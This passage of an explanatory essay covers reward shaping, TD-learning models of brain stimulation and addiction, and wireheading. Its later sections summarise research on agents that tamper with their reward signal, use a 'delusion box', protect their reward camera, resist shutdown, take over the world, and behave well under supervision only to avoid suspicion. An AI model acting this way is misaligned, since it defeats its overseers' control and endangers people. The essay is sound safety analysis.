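With discounting, it is easier to add up the bonuses over the agent's whole future:

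$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the state the agent starts in. The agent can't change that state, so the bonuses don't change the ranking of policies. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10 and stays there. It gains 9 on arrival and then loses 1 at every step. After discounting, these losses add up to exactly 9.

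Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change to it may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of another form can still help, as the one for opening boxes did.

The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential. If the potential is the true value under the best policy, the shaped values are all zero, which makes learning easy. Designers don't know the true values, but they can guess. Ng and colleagues tested an agent on a grid where it lost a point for each step, and where an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and was otherwise replaced by a random one. As the potential, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

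Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping bonuses have the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial values. The potentials act as a first guess, which experience then corrects.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot help every agent. Singh and colleagues argue that a first guess that favours opening boxes would be useful only if it lasted through the half of the agent's life without food. In the world of the worms, the policy that was best under the agent's faulty model got it stuck, so a bonus that kept that policy the best could not have freed it. An agent with a short life or a poor model may need a bonus that permanently changes its behaviour.

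### Sweet taste as a loan

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of taste is a first guess at long-run value that can later be corrected. The proposal uses the distinction between "liking" and "wanting" made by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure something gives, which researchers judge in animals from movements of the face and mouth. "Wanting" is how strongly the animal is drawn to pursue it.

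Animals need nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to find out what a mouthful contained. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. A sweet taste comes at once and is usually a good guide. In Dayan's model, the taste raises a potential $\phi$, which ideally stays high until the gut reports and then drops back. The change in potential enters the TD error alongside the ordinary terms (without discounting):

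$$\delta = r + \big[\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big] + V(s') - V(s)$$

If the food is nourishing, the reward from digestion offsets the fall in the potential. If it isn't, the fall produces a negative error, which propagates back over repeated meals and cancels the value that the sweetness created. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that "wanting" eventually has to pay back.

In one simulation, an agent had a 30% chance of getting food that it would digest several steps later. With a perfect potential, it learned the value of the starting state much faster than without one. Dayan then let the potential fade steadily before digestion was complete. The learned value rose quickly, fell between roughly the 200th and 400th trials, and recovered as the agent learned to allow for the fading.

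Another simulation compared three flavours.

| Flavour | Sweetness | Nutrition | How the agent's valuation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrients | 2 | 0 | Rises very quickly, then falls to zero |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly and ends highest |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared flavours in this way, so these results are predictions, though they have some indirect support. When researchers let animals lick one substance while a tube delivered a different one to the stomach, long-run consumption depended more on what reached the gut than on taste. One group found that sucralose, a sweetener without nutrients, released as much dopamine as sugar did in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system. That is what one would expect if taste contributes to the TD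 error.

A harder problem for the model is that the potential must last as long as digestion, and the animal must track which food it belongs to. Dayan admits that doing this perfectly seems impossible. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals could become very bad at connecting each pellet with its effects.

Singh and colleagues also mention that animals will eagerly eat food with no apparent nutritional benefit. If they stay eager after long experience with such food, then sweetness is partly a reward in its own right, and an animal could keep seeking it without getting any nourishment. Dayan's account predicts that the eagerness will fade.

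### A world of three states

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that if a designer leaves the bonus in the reward with nothing to offset it, even a small bonus can do serious harm. The agent earns points for being where people want it to be, but it may not go on to do anything close to what they would do.

An example from Marklund and colleagues has three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small chance, $\varepsilon$, at each step of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move on to the terminal goal, meaning one wanted for its own sake, where it receives a large reward, $M$. The next step returns it to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or the instrumental state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues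 judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step.

Let $M = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always tries to move on waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step in each of the other two. Each round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 200 − 1 = 199, or about 1.95 per step, and no policy does better. An agent that goes to the instrumental state and stays there gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

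Now suppose the proxy reward for the instrumental state is 10 instead of −1, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. A round trip earns 210, or 2.06 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 10 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues derive a condition for when the agent gets stuck, which in this example is a proxy reward above 1.98 for the instrumental state, just under 1% of the reward at the goal.

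The error that interests them is conflating reward with value. A proxy reward $\hat r$ does this if, after rescaling it or adding a constant, one can write it as a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ under the best policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The degree of conflation is $\beta$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$. This example has no discounting, so a state's value is how much more an agent will collect from that state onwards than it would at its long-run average rate. With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental state has a value of 195.1 and the terminal goal has a value of 198.0. The instrumental state is worth nearly as much as the goal because it is only one step away, so even a small share of its value is a large bonus. When $\beta$ is 0.02, the instrumental state's proxy reward is 2.92, which is enough to trap the agent.

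Their first theorem generalises this to any fixed degree of conflation, however slight. If the reward at the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step. For a degree of at least one-tenth, the proof covers any $M$ above 900 and any $\varepsilon$ below 1 in 30. Making the goal more rewarding doesn't help, because it also raises the value of the instrumental state.

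### Learning a reward from human choices

Means and ends are hard to tell apart when a machine learns what people want by watching them choose. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't reveal whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and picked them for her health. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

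A common way of learning a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The algorithm then finds the reward function that best explains their answers, on the assumption that people tend to choose the clip with more total reward. Van Roy illustrates the problem with this assumption using a robot that must reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, both contain zero reward, so under the assumption people should be indifferent, yet they would choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure. The algorithm can explain that choice only by assigning more reward to the squares nearer the treasure.

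The second theorem describes an extreme case. It assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Each pair of clips shows two single moves from the same state, and there are unlimited comparisons, which together link all the states. Because both clips start in the same state, people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the end states. The algorithm treats this as a difference in reward, so the reward function it learns is the value function, up to an added constant.

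In the numerical example, the algorithm would learn a reward of 195.1 for the instrumental state and 198.0 for the goal. By the third theorem, an agent that maximises a reward learned this way gets stuck in the instrumental state for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 if $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this threshold is just over 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead, and Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem.

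Van Roy describes one remedy: assume from the start that people's choices reflect both reward and value, and learn the two separately. Marklund and colleagues think perfect separation may be too difficult, and their first theorem implies that imperfect separation can still lead to very poor results.

They identify two features of an environment that make conflating means with ends dangerous. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have high value but below-average reward and the agent can visit them any number of times. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to complete the level, and completing the level ends the game. When Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

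Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion briefly, and then for longer and longer. A reward learned from transcripts of their sessions would probably give credit for the brief successes. A cured patient leaves and the AI gets no more reward, so it might get the most reward by prompting one short success after another. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards doing so, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps. This agent has no other goals, so the case differs from the usual argument that agents will avoid being switched off because they need to be running to achieve their other goals.

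These two cases are hypothetical, and the theorems about getting stuck apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They suspect that an error other than conflation caused a similar failure in another game, *Private Eye*, where an agent kept moving back and forth under a suspect's window and sometimes jumped and missed. In their view, the learned reward may have given credit for nearly catching the suspect.

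### Paying for a position or for a change

Ng and colleagues argue that value makes an ideal bonus, while Marklund and colleagues argue that including even a little value in the reward can be disastrous. Both are right because they add value to the reward in different ways. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes these ways for a single function $\Phi$. Direct shaping rewards the agent at every step for the current level of $\Phi$, while potential-based shaping rewards it only for increases in $\Phi$.

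In the three-state example, raising the reward of the instrumental state from −1 to 10 gives the agent a bonus of 11 for each step it spends there. The designer could instead give the agent 11 points when it enters the state and take them back when it leaves.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | With 11 points for each step in the instrumental state | With 11 points on entering and −11 on leaving |
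|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving on | 1.95 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | −1 | 10 | −1 |

An agent that stays still collects the 11 points only once, on arrival in the last column, so they don't affect its long-run average. A much larger bonus wouldn't affect it either, even one equal to the state's full value.

A finding by Knox and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. They used the "advantage" of each action as the reward, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the best one available. The best policy stays the same under that reward. This is to be expected, because the advantage is what one gets on average by adding the true value to the reward as a potential:

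$$r + \gamma V_*(s') - V_*(s)$$

The best action in each state then earns 0 on average, and any worse action earns less. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Errors in the approximation may not cancel around a loop.

The expression above is also the TD error of an agent whose values are correct. A TD agent therefore already treats its own learned reinforcers as changes in value. After the tone comes on, it produces no further error while it continues. The agent can get reward from the tone indefinitely only if someone includes the tone's value in the reward, which can happen by accident with the standard method of learning from human choices.

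## Do brain stimulation and addictive drugs behave as temporal-difference theory predicts?

Animals will work hard for electrical brain stimulation and for drugs that raise dopamine. Both may interfere with the learning rule itself, whereas a designer who rewards a means to a goal too heavily leaves the agent's rule unchanged. These cases are the closest biological analogues to wireheading, and they show how well temporal-difference (TD) learning describes it.

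### Pressing for current

Olds and Milner discovered self-stimulation by accident. Olds recalled in a 1956 article, quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that they had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat walking about an open field, and the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock.

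Olds and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes two days of tests, with three-hour periods when the lever worked and half-hour periods when it did nothing. Olds and Milner scored the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. This measure is coarse, since a rat that pressed only once every 30 seconds could score 100%. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, scored 75 to 92% with the current on and 6 to 21% with it off.

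*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal in later experiments. When the pedal was unconnected, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or less. When the pedal delivered current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. It reached 7,000 presses an hour at one site in the midbrain and was often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, but was only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. At some other sites, rats avoided the current.

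Olds also compared brain stimulation with food. In a maze, hungry rats running for stimulation became as fast as equally hungry rats running for food, and in a straight runway they were much faster. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet, and Olds raised the shock until they refused. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

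Some of the rats became satiated. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day. Another, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. At some sites, hunger also made the current more attractive. One rat responded three times as much when hungry as when full, though only at a weak current.

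None of these comparisons offered hungry rats food and brain stimulation at the same time, so they don't by themselves support the claim that rats will starve because they keep pressing the lever for stimulation.

### Stopping quickly and starting slowly

Oddly, rats tend to give up self-stimulation soon after the current is turned off, and some won't begin a session until the experimenter stimulates them once or twice, which researchers call priming. B. F. Skinner remarked on "puzzling differences" between behaviour reinforced with brain stimulation and behaviour reinforced with food, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022).

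TD learning can explain at least some of the fast extinction. With a learning rate of 0.5, each unrewarded press halves the value of pressing, so seven presses bring it below 1% of its original value. A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour makes seven presses in five seconds. A rat working for food has to stop and eat, so it presses more slowly and takes longer to make the same number of unrewarded presses. Food also usually comes after a chain of cues, such as the noise of the feeder, whereas current arrives with the press. These cues can keep an action going for a while after the food stops, as the tone did for the lever press in the earlier example.

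Priming is harder to explain. A TD agent keeps its values overnight, so it should start pressing as soon as it sees the lever. Olds's maze rats behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three, even though they had not yet received any current that day. Where rats do need priming, stored values can't be all that motivates them. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) propose that a cue's attractiveness depends both on what the animal has learned and on the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. If so, a priming shock might put the brain into a state in which the lever becomes attractive again. The standard TD rule has no term for this effect of brain state.

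### An error that learning cannot cancel

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically. Cocaine, for example, stops cells from taking dopamine back up after they have released it. If dopamine carries the TD error, a drug might produce a positive error however well the animal had predicted its effects. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), turned this idea into a model. In the notation used so far, and leaving aside some details of discounting, the error on taking a drug is

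$$\delta = \max\{\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\;\; D\,\}$$

The drug gives an ordinary reward $r$, which the animal can learn to predict, and a dopamine surge of size $D$, which it can't. The second term in the braces keeps the error from falling below $D$, so each use raises the value of the state that led to the drug by at least the learning rate times $D$.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. Food and the drug each give a reward of 1, and the drug has a $D$ of 0.2. Both values start at 0, and nothing of value follows either reward.

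| Use | Error with food | Value with food | Error with the drug | Value with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

For the first few uses, the drug behaves like a slightly better meal. From the fourth use onwards, the floor makes its value rise by 0.1 every time, without limit. If the drug simply added 0.2 to the ordinary error, it would be no different from a meal worth 1.2. Its value would level off at 1.2, because the prediction would grow until it cancelled the extra 0.2.

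Redish's simulated agent chose between a drug and another reward according to their learned values. The more often it had taken the drug, the more likely it was to choose the drug again, but it would still choose the alternative if that reward was large enough. Raising the cost reduced drug-taking less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish suggested that this might be why paying people with vouchers to stay off cocaine is only partly effective.

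Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value in a real brain grows without limit. In another version of the simulation, each use weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. Values then stayed finite, and the other results were similar.

### Testing the model on rats

The model predicts that a trained animal will show two dopamine responses, one to the cue and another to the drug. Recordings partly support this. In rats trained to expect cocaine after a light and sound, both the cue and the drug raised dopamine. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, point out that the dopamine response to food shrinks as a rat learns to expect it, while the response to cocaine persists. But cocaine's effect is delayed, spread out and not clearly tied to particular events, so it isn't much like the brief, well-timed error in the equation. Later recordings also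 found the two responses in different parts of the nucleus accumbens.

Blocking provides a stricter test. A drug should prevent blocking because the error is at least $D$ on every trial, even when another cue already predicts the drug. With the numbers in the table, an added cue would gain 0.1 in value per trial.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reviews experiments that tested the model. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that rats showed blocking even when the reward was a drug. In 2010 Marks and colleagues reported a different test that also went against the model. Their rats first learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and gave smaller doses for pressing the other. According to the model, even a small dose should add to the remaining lever's value. Instead, the rats behaved more as if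 a dose smaller than expected was a disappointment.

Redish's reply is that most animals that take drugs never become addicted. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues tested blocking with food and with nicotine in the same rats. All of the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine instead learned about the added cue, as the model predicts. This is good evidence that the model describes something real in some animals. But it also narrows the model's claim, and the equation doesn't explain why $D$ should matter in only a minority of rats.

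In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues changed the temporal-difference equation by assuming that long-term drug use raises the level against which the brain judges every reward. Their model allows blocking with cocaine and accounts for greater impulsivity about other rewards after long exposure to the drug.

If a drug's extra error builds up value in the cues that precede it, those cues should come to excite dopamine cells more than cues for food or water do. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, taught rats that one tone meant sugar water, another meant an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. The 21 dopamine cells they compared responded about equally to the tones for sugar and for the drug. Yet when each reward required more and more work, the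 rats worked harder for the drug.

In a second experiment, one sound was followed by water and another by the same water plus remifentanil. Most of the rats reacted more eagerly to the drug's sound. Their dopamine cells responded only slightly more to it than to the other sound, and the same slight difference appeared in rats given saline instead of the drug.

The opioid had a more general effect. Dopamine cells in the exposed rats fired faster at rest and responded more strongly to ordinary rewards and their cues. One exposed rat showed no special interest in the sound associated with the drug, and its cells looked more like those of rats that had never had the drug. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids make dopamine cells more responsive overall, instead of adding more and more value to particular cues. They tested only male rats and one opioid, so cocaine or nicotine could still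 work differently.

A further difficulty is that rats' preferences depend on the test. When the number of lever presses required for each dose keeps doubling, rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between two levers, most of them reliably chose saccharin. Redish's model assigns each reward a single value, so the preference should be the same in both tests. Redish now thinks that the tests engage different decision systems, probably habit in the first and deliberation in the second. The minority of rats that choose cocaine are also the ones that will cross a shock to get it. Nobody has yet established whether they are the same rats that fail to show blocking.

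Gambling can become an addiction without any drug, and *Disordered gambling* objects that, in Redish's model, only drugs can cause addiction. By 2021 Redish had come to treat the runaway error as one of several decision-making faults that can lead to addiction, along with bad planning, steep discounting of the future and habits that form too quickly.

Olds's rats do not seem to have had a runaway prediction error either. They usually pressed at a steady rate within each hour and over days or months, as one would expect if the stimulation were a large ordinary reward that they had learned to predict. A rat pressing 5,000 times an hour may be unable to press faster, but another that pressed about 750 times an hour also held steady over 15 days. This evidence is indirect because pressing rate reflects value imperfectly and an electrode excites many kinds of cells at once.

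### Wanting what one does not like

The rat at the lever may not have been enjoying itself, although Olds wrote of "pleasure" systems in the brain and many people assumed that dopamine was the chemical of pleasure. Berridge and Terry Robinson tested this assumption by altering dopamine and opioid signals in rats and watching their faces. Changing the dopamine signals affected how hard the rats would work for a reward, but only changing the opioid signals affected their expressions of pleasure.

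Brain stimulation can increase liking without increasing wanting, and the reverse. In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers describes experiments in which stimulating one area made animals show more pleasure in their food without eating more of it, while stimulating another made them eat more vigorously without showing more pleasure. A few people with electrodes they could switch on themselves used them almost continually, yet showed little enjoyment. They mostly reported an urge to press the button again.

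The brain therefore seems to divide the roles that a single reward number plays in standard reinforcement learning. It has a pleasure response, a signal that drives learning, and a pull towards things, which can change in strength from moment to moment. An electrode or a drug may take over one of these without affecting the others. Redish likens the learned value of a state more to wanting than to liking, and sees dopamine as necessary for acquiring wants, not as the want itself.

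This leaves the electrode's place in the TD rule uncertain. It could act as the reward $r$, which the animal learns to predict, or add directly to the prediction error $\delta$, as Steinberg and colleagues intended their laser to do. Keiflin and Janak note that rodents will stimulate their own dopamine cells at high rates, but this fits either reading. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* found that what rats learn from such stimulation depends on its frequency, so even a laser aimed at one type of cell may not always play the same role.

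### Snakes on drugs

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) looked for addiction in a program that plays Snake. In this game, a snake moves around a grid and grows one cell longer with each seed it eats. The game ends if the snake hits a wall or its own body. The researchers added a "drug" that gave $k$ times the reward of a seed but made the snake $u$ cells longer, and so more likely to hit itself. The agent used Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each state.

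They called behaviour addictive if the agent preferred the drug although it led to a worse position than a seed would, and they derived a condition under which this must happen. Eating the drug instead of a seed gains $k-1$ seeds' worth of reward at once. The most it can cost later is all the seeds that would fit on the grid, discounted by one step. On a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells, with a snake that starts at length $L_0$, the drug is therefore sure to win if

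$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

They also required $k$ to be less than $u$, so that a snake that filled the grid by eating drugs would earn less reward than one that filled it by eating seeds.

| Experiment | Drug's reward, in seeds ($k$) | Growth from the drug, in cells ($u$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |

Agents in the first experiment, where the drug did nothing, scored best and mostly ate seeds. Agents in the other two experiments settled on poorer strategies and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration during training might have solved the problem.

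The third experiment doesn't meet the first condition, although they describe it as meeting both. On their 8-by-8 grid, with a starting length of 4 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds, but it was worth 6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still have appeared, but the experiment didn't test the derivation.

The Snake drug also differs from the drug in Redish's model because it is a larger ordinary reward with no $D$. The agent can therefore learn to predict it exactly, and the drug's value will level off. If the agent's value estimates are correct and it still prefers the drug, the drug yields more discounted future reward. This agent has learned well from a badly chosen reward, which Everitt and colleagues would call gaming the reward function rather than tampering with it.

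### How the rat found the lever

Self-stimulation fits the definition of wireheading better than the Snake game does, because the lever acts on the animal's internal signals and does nothing for its needs. But experimenters had already implanted an electrode in the rat's brain and wired it to a lever that the rat was likely to press by accident. The rat did not work out that its brain contained a reward signal and then look for a way to control it. It could learn from one or two presses followed by current, and at the best sites it was pressing steadily within a minute or two.

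Drug use starts in a similar way. A plant or a laboratory supplies a chemical that happens to act on the brain's dopamine system, and the user learns from the result. Planning can come later, as in Redish's example of an addict who robs a shop for drug money, which is not a well-practised habit. Planning can also come first, through a mistaken belief, as when a teenager starts smoking to look cool. The teenager wants admiration and has no plan to seize a reward signal. Many people who know exactly what a drug would do to them still don't take it.

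These cases are therefore good evidence about what a learner does after it gains control of its own reward by accident, but much weaker evidence about whether it would seek that control. A model-free agent in software would need a similar accident. This could happen if someone left the means of tampering within reach or if the agent explored widely enough to find them.

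## Why would an ideal reward maximiser take over its reward signal, and what would stop it?

Unlike the rat, which had to find the lever by accident, an agent that plans with a model of the world can predict what would happen if it interfered with the machinery that delivers its reward, provided its model includes that machinery.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable program tries to win. A far more capable one could also consider altering its sensor so that it always reports 1. For each action $a$, a reward maximiser adds up the rewards it might receive, weighted by their probabilities:

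$$V_{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to ending up in state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to receiving reward $r$ there. Suppose the program expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest. Honest play then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while altering the sensor has an expected reward of nearly 1. The formula has no term for how the reward came about. The argument requires that the agent can tamper with the sensor and that its model correctly predicts the result.

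### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalised the argument. Its agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what perfect planning would lead to.

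All the agent's observations of the rest of the world pass through the delusion box, and part of each action is a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to replace them with anything, including an observation that carries the maximum reward of 1.

The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would expect from honest work if the box does exist. Trying the box is worth at least $P$, since it pays 1 if the box is there and at worst 0 if it isn't. Ignoring the box is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Trying it is sure to be better when

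$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. It may well use the box when it is less sure than this, because the calculation assumes the worst case for trying the box and the best case for ignoring it.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents with other aims.

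| What the agent maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, it sets its reward to 1 |
| Success at a goal defined by its observations | Yes, it shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, it feeds itself a predictable series |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides the more complex world that it could learn about |

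Removing the reward signal is therefore not enough. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its goal concerns its observations, which it also controls. It even has to blind itself to the world, whereas the reward maximiser can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged.

A reward maximiser needs that clear view if something can harm it. In a second version of the problem, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. With the box set to 1, the agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so in a simplified case its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of their results, and the survival result depends on special conditions, so it is suggestive rather than general.

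*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a small browser demonstration in which an approximation of AIXI searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six moves ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the other tile is within six moves, then heads straight for that tile. After that, every action yields the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

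The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have predicted the tile's effect. The demonstration shows what a planner does with that knowledge, but not how an agent would acquire it.

### What is the reward for?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

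Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The designers wanted the agent to care about the number on the box, but no experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in favour of the distal one, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera.

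The agent would then have reason to protect the camera. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, explains that the agent could always spend more energy reducing the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person interferes. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people no energy to live on.

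This conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in his Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents built to plan differently, one of which Cohen has designed |
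| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its actions give it some way to take over, which it is likely to find | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, if it cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens |
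| It can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | Cohen gives no case and thinks this assumption is clearly true |

The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, and designers might try to make it false. During training, they could stage a few tricks with paper and press a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that the agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which is only a little more complicated than the same hypothesis without the button. Cohen would still like researchers to find out whether enough such measures could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously.

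The interviewers also asked why the agent would take over the world when it could change a line of its own code. Cohen answered that people would notice the change and switch the agent off, so the change alone wouldn't maximise its long-run reward.

Another objection is that training uses reward to select behaviour and need not produce an agent that wants reward. Whether real training produces anything like an ideal reward maximiser is a separate question, but Cohen thinks the argument holds whether or not the signal is called reward. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation.

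Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution selected us for leaving descendants but few of us try to leave as many as possible. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted us to them. A learning algorithm with a good world model could train an agent on imagined versions of such situations before they happened.

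Cohen also doubts that several advanced agents would keep one another in check. Two agents could each secure the maximum reward by cooperating with each other and excluding people. If their designers gave them directly opposed rewards, the balance would last only until one agent gained an advantage. The argument about cooperation assumes that each agent can trust the other's offer, which is far from obvious.

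Cohen accepts that an agent concerned only with the next hour would probably not try to take over the world, but its designers would have to make sure it couldn't tamper with the clock. Cohen and colleagues also discuss other possible safeguards, including having the agent imitate people or avoid risk, and have concerns about all of them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an agent that expects to take over later. Such an agent might gain so much from tampering with its reward signal then that its present rewards would hardly matter, and it would pursue them mainly to avoid suspicion. If so, the designers could learn very little from its good behaviour under supervision.

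### Valuing the world instead of the signal

All of this follows from ranking futures by reward, so several researchers have proposed changing what the agent maximises. Hibbard replaces reward with a utility function $u(s)$, which scores the states in the agent's own model of the world. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the agent then maximises

$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

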